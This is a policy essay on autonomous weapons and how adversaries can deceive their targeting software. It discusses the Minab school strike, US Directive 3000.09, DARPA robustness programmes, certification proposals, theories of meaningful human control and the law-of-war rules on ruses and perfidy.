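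Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They don't examine the evidence in detail, so the footnote is a reason to treat the reports with caution but doesn't refute them.

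The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If officers accepted names because they trusted the program too much, training or more time might help. If commanders had decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, a reviewer could follow the rules and still approve the errors. In either case, checking that the target is a man would catch very few of the program's mistakes, because most men in Gaza were not militants.

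#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) puts the death toll at 157 to 168, using figures from the research group Airwars. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. A preliminary American inquiry found that the target coordinates were based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165 at Iranian school*.

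The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so most of what is public about the cause comes from anonymous officials. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI. They said the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt it. Early commentary had blamed AI because American forces were using Maven, a system that combines intelligence and helps to plan strikes. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the error by comparing satellite pictures or searching the internet,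 where the school was easy to find.

Later reports suggest that reviewers may have had reason for doubt. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays their account, adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected changes at the site, but that its findings never reached the target database. An official also told Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets didn't know.

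O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, lists over-reliance on AI, the old intelligence and the ignored warnings among the causes that officials have given to the press. These explanations are compatible, because an old database entry can be a human mistake, and software that lets planners work faster makes it less likely that anyone checks the entry. The public evidence that the data was outdated is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused the strike.

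If these accounts are right, correct information about the building existed in several places but didn't reach the people who needed it. The same failure would help an enemy who alters a scene, because a second source can expose the deception only if its reports reach the supervisor. The speed of the campaign probably made such failures more likely. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time for review.

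Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. An army that doesn't compare the targets it approved with what it actually hit can't estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. It would also be slow to notice if that number rose because an enemy had learned to deceive its software.

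## What can testing and limits on use do that a supervisor cannot?

A supervisor has a few seconds to check a target and sees only what the display shows. Before a weapon enters service, engineers have months to look for ways to deceive it, and commanders can decide in advance where it may attack and for how long. These safeguards don't depend on anyone noticing a wrong label in time, and some of them limit the damage even if nobody learns what went wrong.

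### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics after seeing how the weapon behaves. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone that only follows a target chosen by its operator has to pass such tests.

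Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects rather than people.

Each approval covers only particular conditions, so the weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Before a weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. In principle, this requirement addresses Moore's worry about slow retraining.

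In the directive, "sufficient confidence" has replaced the stricter word "ensure", as Paul Scharre pointed out in an annotated copy for CNAS (2023), an American think tank. The new wording may be more honest, because no test can guarantee success against every opponent, but officials now decide how much confidence is enough. The directive also sets a goal of reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without giving a number. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it lacks specific testing protocols for AI and assigns that guidance to the Pentagon's AI office.

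The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has considered requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver to legislators within 30 days, according to text collected by the policy database ETO AGORA.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones or software that isn't part of a weapon. A surveillance drone that mislabels a truck and sends the truck's position to an artillery battery could therefore go without these tests, although the people in the truck would be in the same danger. Just Security notes that AI already does some of the targeting before anyone aims a weapon, which makes rules about individual weapons less adequate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

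### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The 2023 text still appears to be in force in early December 2026, three months after the deadline that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set for an update. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews after that.

The memorandum does not make clear whether the tests will become stricter or looser. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be reliable and robust. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance in conditions a system was not intended for, and deception often creates such conditions.

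Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the existing reviews a legal requirement and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. If those records survived the strike, they could help investigators find out whether an enemy had caused an error.

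Under the same draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. But the Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the testing.

### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An ordinary test runs a program on a fixed set of scenes. In an adaptive test, people who play the enemy (a *red team*) learn how the defence works and keep trying until they beat it or run out of time.

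Research on image classifiers shows how much difference independent testing can make. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven made attacks harder to calculate without removing the weakness, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence. These experiments used image files rather than physical objects, but they are a strong reason to distrust a defence that only its makers have tested.

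DARPA had similar concerns when it started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Existing defences were designed for specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019), and GARD was meant to produce a new generation of defences. DARPA's *GARD*, the agency's summary of the programme, describes the trend that made this difficult: attackers needed less and less knowledge of a system, while their methods held up better against defences.

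DARPA (2021) released a testbed, data sets and software with which other researchers could evaluate defences. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that its GARD programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and altered images, and told ClearanceJobs (2024) that the Pentagon could adapt the tools to its own needs. A state-of-the-art defence is better than the alternatives but may still be quite weak, and GARD's clearest public result is a better way of measuring defences.

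A later DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a model red team for military AI. It is meant to assess autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA says on its website that it started the programme because researchers had tested attacks mostly under controlled conditions and had not demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown".

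SABER's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA's news service that there was no well-developed capability to assess AI systems already on the battlefield for vulnerabilities. If he is right, the Pentagon required tests against adaptive adversaries before it had a good way to carry them out. DARPA appears to have published no results from SABER by early December 2026, either because it has none yet or because it is keeping them secret.

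### What better software can and can't do

Engineers can train a program on correctly labelled deceptive pictures. Madry and colleagues tried this in a 2018 paper, using a standard collection of small photographs. Before this training, their program labelled 95.2 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5 percent of pictures altered to deceive it. Training on altered pictures raised its score on them to 45.8 percent but lowered its score on unaltered pictures to 87.3 percent.

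By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had raised the score on altered pictures to about 74 percent, under a harder test. That is a large improvement, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked, even though the task was simple and researchers had studied it for years. The figures also cover only slight changes to image files, so they don't show how well a system would handle an object that changes the scene in some other way.

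Software can also warn that a picture differs from its training data. Such a warning might have helped in the Air Force experiment, where the program kept reporting high confidence after a change of sensor. The warning is less dependable against an enemy who knows about it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting deceptive images and found ways to evade all of them.

Warnings also lose value when most of them are false. Suppose an enemy has arranged 10 of 1,000 scenes to deceive the targeting system, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It gives 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. An operator who checks each warning and finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven may stop looking carefully.

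A weapon without a supervisor could break off its attack whenever it gets a warning. Some wrong strikes would then become wasted flights, which is better for civilians. But an enemy could also protect real vehicles just by making them look strange.

Adding a second, independent sensor involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an enemy can deceive each sensor 20 percent of the time, and deceiving one doesn't change the chance of deceiving the other. If the weapon attacks only when both sensors agree, the enemy can cause a wrong strike 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But the enemy can now hide a real tank by deceiving either sensor, which works 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). An army that wants to miss fewer tanks will be tempted to let either sensor authorize the attack, which lowers the chance of hiding a tank to 4 percent but raises the chance of a wrong strike to 36 percent.

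The 4 percent figure also depends on the sensors being independent, but the clothing tests showed that one object can sometimes deceive two kinds of camera.

### Limits on where, when and how often a weapon may attack

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Commanders can also limit the types of target and the number of attacks, and the UN drafts contain similar limits.

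Limits on time and area have an advantage over better software because the weapon doesn't need its camera to apply them. A clock and a position are enough, so nothing an enemy places in the scene can extend the attack. (A false GPS signal could still lead the weapon out of its area.)

By contrast, a limit on target type depends on the same classifier that the enemy is trying to deceive. If the software labels a civilian truck as a tank, a rule that permits attacks only on tanks won't protect the truck. Such a limit helps most when the permitted targets don't resemble anything civilian. Even then it can fail, as when Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

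Limiting the area where a weapon can be used reduces the number of people an error can harm. In a stretch of desert or sea without civilians, a deceived weapon will usually be wasted, though it could still hit friendly forces. The commander has to know that the area is empty of civilians, and the record in Minab shows how out of date such knowledge can be. An enemy can also deceive a weapon inside the permitted area as easily as outside it.

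A limit on duration gives the scene less time to change after a person last checked it. In Tan's example, a tank formation scattered within 20 minutes. A short flight does not protect against a deception already in place at launch.

Limiting the number of attacks helps most when many weapons share the same software. In the earlier example, ten drones ran one program and an object had a 30 percent chance of deceiving all of them, for an average of three wrong strikes. Suppose the army instead sends two drones and checks what they hit before sending the rest. The object can then cause at most two wrong strikes, and the average falls to 0.6. This works only if someone can see the result and recognise the error. The army also gives up surprise and the advantage of attacking all at once, which are among the main reasons for using a swarm.

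### The case for certifying weapons

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks people have the most meaningful control over a weapon long before it reaches its target. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control.

She argues, in part, that people make poor decisions at the moment of attack. In 1994 American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Time pressure leads people to overlook relevant information, and even an attentive person takes about half a second to react.

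Cummings's other main example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Planners had used faulty maps, and reviewers missed the mistake before the mission. Cummings concludes that for a fixed target, human control matters most when people approve the target. She points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles already hit well-mapped buildings more accurately than pilots do, with nobody controlling the missiles in the final seconds.

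Cummings would require two kinds of certification. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military would have to prove through objective testing that the weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon passed the tests, she thinks armies would be obliged to use it.

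In 2019, she didn't think weapons that rely on machine learning to find moving targets could pass, and she wanted people to keep that task for the time being. She wrote that engineers didn't know how to predict when an image-recognition program would misidentify something. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in 2025 that certification procedures were still based on conventional weapons and offered little clarity on how to measure AI.

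### Deceptions that nobody has thought of

A certificate, like any accuracy rate, applies only to scenes similar to those the testers chose. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate in such scenes is below about 0.3 percent, but an enemy has good reason to look for other kinds of scenes.

This affects Cummings's standard of doing better than people. Suppose, using invented rates, that a weapon is wrong in 2 percent of ordinary scenes and people are wrong in 10 percent. In scenes that an enemy has arranged to deceive the weapon, it is wrong in 80 percent and people in 15 percent. The weapon loses its advantage once the enemy arranges about 11 percent of the scenes. A certificate based on ordinary scenes would show the weapon making one-fifth as many errors as people, and nobody can know beforehand what share of scenes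 an enemy will manage to arrange.

Simulation can add many more scenes, but programmers still have to decide what to put in them. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told diplomats in *Box IV* (2026) that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only if it is a simpler, deterministic one. That seems too strong, since a simulation can also expose faults in complicated software. But a weapon that passes could still be fooled by a deception the programmers didn't imagine.

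Supporters of certification can reply that human operators also face tricks nobody trained them for. The Patriot crews did no better in an unfamiliar situation than their equipment. A person with a clear view and some time may still notice that a scene is odd without having seen one like it before, but Cummings says those conditions are missing at the moment of attack.

Given this objection, a permanent certificate can't be the only safeguard. Certification is still useful, because testing can keep out weapons with weaknesses that a competent red team would find. A certificate could list the countermeasures that testers tried and lapse when the enemy adopts a new one, much as the American directive requires a new review. But the army would first have to notice the new countermeasure, and weapons already in the air would still be running the old software.

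### A data link that an enemy can jam

Keeping a person involved until impact requires a working data link. Designers must therefore decide what a weapon does when jamming cuts that link, and each option has a drawback.

The weapon can break off its attack if it loses contact with its supervisor. Cummings mentions the Global Hawk, an American surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield when this happens. An attack drone that did the same would never strike unsupervised, but any enemy with a good jammer could stop the attack.

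A weapon that loses its signal can also continue towards a target that a person has already chosen, though the person can no longer correct that choice. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in an operation called Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators selected the targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal.

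The weapon can also go on to choose a target itself. According to a 2021 UN report, Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have been used this way in Libya to attack retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drones were autonomous.

Suppose a supervisor catches 90 percent of induced errors while the link works, but jamming cuts the link in 60 percent of attacks. If the drones keep operating without the link, the supervisor catches only 36 percent of errors overall (0.4 × 0.9). This calculation treats lost links as random, so the true share could be even lower if the enemy jams the area around a deception, where a supervisor would be most useful.

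Both sides in Ukraine fly drones on thin optical cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect, though the cable limits their range and can break. Commanders could also set different rules for different places, such as letting a drone continue without a link over open sea but not over a town. Losing the link would then have less serious consequences, but the enemy would gain some protection in towns.

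### Who benefits when a weakness becomes public?

Publishing a weakness gives defenders a chance to repair it but also reveals it to the enemy. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, favoured openness. He told MeriTalk that cryptographers had embraced transparency and found that technology improves when outsiders can try to break it.

The comparison with cryptography has limits. Cryptographers can publish a method because its security depends on a secret key, which users can replace. Classifiers have no replaceable key, and years of open research have made them harder to deceive without removing the weakness. Armies may also be unable to update every weapon quickly. Publication helps the defender most if a repair reaches the weapons before the enemy can use the published information.

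Secrecy offers limited protection because an enemy can examine captured weapons, as Ukraine did with an unencrypted Russian drone. It also makes it hard for outsiders to trust a certificate. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. In its memorandum, the White House asks for standard test methods at "appropriate classification levels" and for publication only where appropriate. The public therefore can't tell whether a given American weapon has passed a test against deception, or how difficult the test was.

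Civilian researchers who find a weakness usually tell the manufacturer before they publish, as the FlyTrap team did. This practice works less well in war. A Ukrainian engineer who finds a weakness in a Russian drone has no reason to tell its maker, even if fixing the weakness would also make the drone less likely to hit the wrong building.

Armed forces could publish how they test their weapons and how often the weapons fail, while keeping the specific deceptions secret. The Senate committee's proposed repository would collect some of the necessary data. But an enemy can use even a bare failure rate to decide which weapon is worth studying, so armed forces might share the most sensitive figures only with legislators, allied governments or outside reviewers with security clearance.

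## What does meaningful human control require when the enemy can deceive the weapon?

Testing and limits on use won't stop every deception, so someone may eventually approve an attack because the enemy has tricked the system into mislabeling the target. Whether that person controls the attack they approved depends on what "meaningful human control" means.

### Where the phrase comes from

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into wider use in April 2013, although Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) notes that a writer named Adams had used it about robotic warfare around 2001. The British government had just assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine was looser. A 2011 doctrine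 note held that a drone could lawfully attack based on its own sensors alone, provided its control system properly assessed the legal principles. Someone always sets a few parameters for a weapon's mission, so promising "human control" ruled out very little.

The group therefore set out what control should involve. An operator needs adequate information about the target area, including why the system suggested a particular target. The operator must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

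Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in 2014 that others were dropping those words, which left it unclear whether people should control the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. The difference matters when the enemy uses deception, because a commander may be able to direct a drone and stop it at will but still have little control over a particular attack if the enemy has falsified the target's appearance.

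The group left the word "meaningful" open on purpose. Article 36 (2016) explained that it marks a threshold for states to define, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. But the group did hold that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The 2016 paper's revised requirements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and a framework of accountability.

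### An approved attack on the wrong vehicle

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to look for military vehicles along a road. The enemy has altered a civilian minibus so that the drone's software labels it as a military vehicle, though anyone at the roadside would see a minibus. The operator's display shows a map with the symbol for a military vehicle and a high confidence score. The operator follows the procedure, notices nothing unusual and, with time to spare, approves a strike that kills the passengers.

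The strike meets two requirements on the 2013 list, because the operator took a positive action and the army knows who approved it. It may not meet the information requirement. The operator knew that the system had suggested the minibus because the software had classified it as military, but that classification was false. One could argue that the information was still "adequate" by the usual standards. It clearly wasn't "accurate", so the strike fails the 2016 version.

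Taken literally, though, the demand for accuracy is too strict, because any commander who acted on a scout's false report would then have lost control of the attack. Enemies have always tried to plant false reports, and Article 36 itself accepts some uncertainty about the context. A more workable reading would require that the operator have a reasonable way to discover the error. In the minibus case the operator had none, because the display showed only the software's conclusion. With a clear video of the road, the same operator might have refused.

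Article 36 also argues that users have less control over a weapon when it operates over a larger area or for longer, because they know less about what it will encounter. But limits on time and area don't protect against a deception that is already in place.

### Three jobs for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive the requirements for human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. One objection is that such weapons would break the law of war, so a person must act as a fail-safe to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine makes a mistake. Another is that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful attack, so control must ensure that someone is accountable. The last concerns human dignity, so a moral agent, rather than a machine, must make decisions about people's lives.

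In the minibus case, the fail-safe does not work. A moral agent made the decision only in a thin sense, because the operator meant to destroy a military vehicle and never considered the passengers. Accountability is harder to assess, because a war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and an operator who honestly believed the display may have had none of these. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this problem for weapons that select their own targets, but here it arises even though a person approved the strike.

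They use five levels of control, adapted from the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey, and say where each would be acceptable, because they don't think one rule can suit every weapon.

| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
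| 3 | Software selects targets and a person must approve the attack | Against targets that people chose and mapped in advance, or where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks targets, and a person can stop it | In defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Levels 3 and 4 would need international agreement, and a weapon that loiters, learns or flies in a swarm would normally need level 1 or 2.

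These rules would have forbidden the strike on the minibus, which took place at level 3 on a road with civilian traffic. But level 2 might not have saved the passengers, because the operator would have chosen from a list of vehicles labelled by the same software, and the minibus could have been on it. Even level 1 helps only if the person uses a source other than the software's map to select the target.

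The levels describe who decides, but a fail-safe also depends on what information that person has. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat this separately, as part of the quality of human involvement. They say operators need understandable information about the data the machine is processing, an explanation of why it proposes an attack, and training in its limits. Against deception, the quality of the operator's information seems at least as important as the division of decisions between people and machines, which they consider the more crucial issue.

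### Does the weapon respond to the right reasons?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which you control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is your own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on a reason they recognise, while brainwashing can make them act on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process and set two necessary conditions for control.

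The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different, a test borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Software that tracks military vehicles would, in a wide range of circumstances, label a vehicle as military if it were military and not if it were civilian. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It wasn't tracking the animals, because it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

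Tracking fails in the minibus case because the commander wanted to attack military vehicles, but the software responded to features that the enemy had given a civilian one. The condition requires the software to respond correctly in enough of the relevant circumstances, not in all of them. For a weapon, those circumstances surely include scenes arranged by an enemy, since its users expect to face one. Being right in 99 out of 100 ordinary scenes is therefore not enough to show that the software tracks military vehicles.

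The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Whether tracing fails depends on what people knew before the strike. If the commander knew that an enemy could deceive the software in this way, and still sent the drone to a civilian road with a display that showed no video, the condition holds and the commander has a lot to answer for. If the engineers knew of the weakness and assumed that commanders would allow for it, while the commander assumed that the engineers had fixed it, nobody meets both parts, and adding another approval step wouldn't change that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a machine's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

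The enemy bears some of the blame too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that if someone secretly tampers with a car's brakes, responsibility for the crash can pass from the driver to that person. The enemy who altered the minibus resembles that person. But blaming the enemy doesn't put the army in control, because tracing requires understanding among the people who design and deploy the weapon. An army at war, unlike the driver, also has reason to expect sabotage.

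On this account, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly hard. The designers of the minibus operator's display failed in this duty if they left out the video without good reason.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest that people can gain control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. This is sensible for traffic but works less well in war, where the enemy arranges part of the surroundings.

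### Do weaknesses to deception strengthen the case for human control?

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a program label them as ostriches. No person would make that mistake, and in war it could be catastrophic, because the principle of distinction normally protects a school bus. Amoroso and colleagues argue that no patch is available because the weakness is inherent in the deep-learning methods in use.

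Amoroso and colleagues then consider that autonomous weapons may one day outperform good soldiers on average. Even then, a weapon could make a disastrous error that a person would have avoided, and an enemy can try to create situations where this happens. They want a high standard of human control as a precaution, since nobody knows which weaknesses will turn up next.

They also write that, until recently, people scarcely considered deliberate attacks of this kind on autonomous weapons a serious possibility. This overstates the novelty, since Defense One (2015) had already proposed "human firewalls" against hacking and spoofing. The experimental evidence about machine learning was newer.

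Other researchers who study deception warn that when a weapon selects its own targets, a deception may stay hidden until it is too late, and the weapon may act too fast for people who do notice to stop it. This is a strong objection to using such weapons among civilians, but it does not show that human approval is enough. In the minibus case, a person approved the attack, and the deception stayed hidden just as long.

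Amoroso and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They describe an experiment in which a program correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck, but its explanation for the label pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background. An enemy might therefore corrupt the explanations meant to help an operator. Software that only advises people on targets is vulnerable too. Amoroso and colleagues say that someone must clarify what it would mean to take every possible precaution against such attacks, but they don't do so in detail. Their argument supports control by a person with an independent view of the target much more strongly than control by one who approves whatever the software proposes.

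The same goes for their verification proposal. They favour a "glass box", an idea from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), in which each weapon securely records evidence that its operators exercised the required control. Inspectors could ask for the record if they suspected a violation. In the minibus case, the record would show a proper approval, and inspectors would learn of the false label only if the record also included the camera's original picture.

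Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) describes the best-known case of a human fail-safe that worked. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

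Petrov had no better picture than the minibus operator, but his general knowledge gave him a reason to doubt the machine. Such knowledge can sometimes replace a second sensor. However, nobody was trying to deceive him. An enemy trying to do so would have chosen a more plausible number of missiles, just as an enemy who alters a minibus will probably put it where the operator expects a military vehicle. Scharre suggests that soldiers might ignore a radio order to attack their own side as a "not-very-clever enemy ruse", but a cleverer ruse would be harder to spot.

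### People are deceived too

Heller (2023), a professor of international law, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized human, when real soldiers have biases, negative emotions and physical limits that distort their decisions, especially in danger. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers ever have. The dispute continues. Heller replied to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), and the law article *Programmed to Obey* (2025) expressly takes no position on whether such weapons can outperform people.

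Heller's objection applies well to the minibus operator, who was conscientious and still approved the strike. People with a good view can make such errors too, as pilots did when they bombed dummy tanks in Kosovo. But a weapon that complies better with the law on average may do worse than soldiers in scenes an enemy has prepared.

People can also help prevent further errors after failing to prevent the first. In Scharre's account of the two Patriot accidents, the operators didn't save either aircraft, but they quickly regained control once they saw something was wrong. He thinks the conditions behind the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred. The day after that accident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, and Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting until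 it ran out of missiles.

Someone who learned about the minibus passengers could likewise hold back the other drones before the enemy repeated the trick. They would have to learn of it quickly, though, and a map symbol that disappears after the strike doesn't show who was in the vehicle.

Cummings goes further in Technology and Society and calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can abort, a task at which people often fail. She proposes certifying weapons against human performance instead, which would help in the minibus case only if the tests included this kind of deception. Her standard could include such tests, since she accepts that enemies could exploit the weaknesses of computer vision.

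Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to judge reliability by the weapon alone and leave out the people who use it. The weapon's defenders also need to account for those people. A fair test would compare software on its own with both a person who watches clear video and a person who approves symbols on a map.

### Can people exercise control earlier?

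Some accounts place control well before the attack. Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, argues that procedures such as NATO's targeting process can keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the final stage. On this view, commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who ignore them will be responsible for the result. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell disagree, and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it starts. A commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law interprets human control even more broadly than Roorda does, to include all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

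Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an event from far away and long before it happens, but they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to control them this way. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists six matters a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, how well its operators are trained, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over. Even this demanding list omits an enemy who deceives the weapon by altering a minibus, without touching the software.

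Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a similar Dutch approach, which locates control in the planning of an attack. They find it largely unhelpful when a weapon pursues targets that turn up during the mission, as the minibus did. Planners could still have kept the drone away from civilian traffic or insisted on video, either of which might well have saved the passengers. But planners have to guess what the enemy will do, and the enemy can respond to the plan. Only someone involved later can react to the altered minibus, and only if they can see it.

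This is hardest to arrange where armies most want autonomy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that AI's fragility is most dangerous and automation bias strongest in the same conditions that make autonomy useful, such as jammed communications and the need for speed. ARI wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. If the law required only that a person approve each attack, the strike on the minibus would have complied. To protect the passengers, the law would also have to specify what the approver must be able to see and what the weapon does if they can't see it.

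## What does the law of war say about deceiving an autonomous weapon?

The enemy who altered the minibus and the army that fired on it both have duties under international humanitarian law. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States or Israel. Many of its rules still bind those two countries as *customary law*, which arises when states consistently follow a practice because they think the law requires it.

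The drafters of the Protocol didn't have machine learning in mind, and the text doesn't mention deceiving a machine. Lawyers therefore have to apply rules about deceiving people to deceiving machines, and they disagree about several of the results.

### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

Article 37 of the Protocol permits *ruses of war*, which are acts that are meant to mislead an enemy or make them act recklessly, and that break no other rule. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Wooden rocket launchers and dummy tanks are plainly ruses. Tyres on bombers and clothing that hides soldiers from a detector probably are too, because neither suggests that the law protects the target. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik likewise treats most countermeasures against AI as lawful ruses.

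The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means inviting an enemy to trust that the law entitles them to protection, or requires them to give it, while intending to betray that trust. The standard case is soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire. The treaty also lists pretending to be wounded or a civilian.

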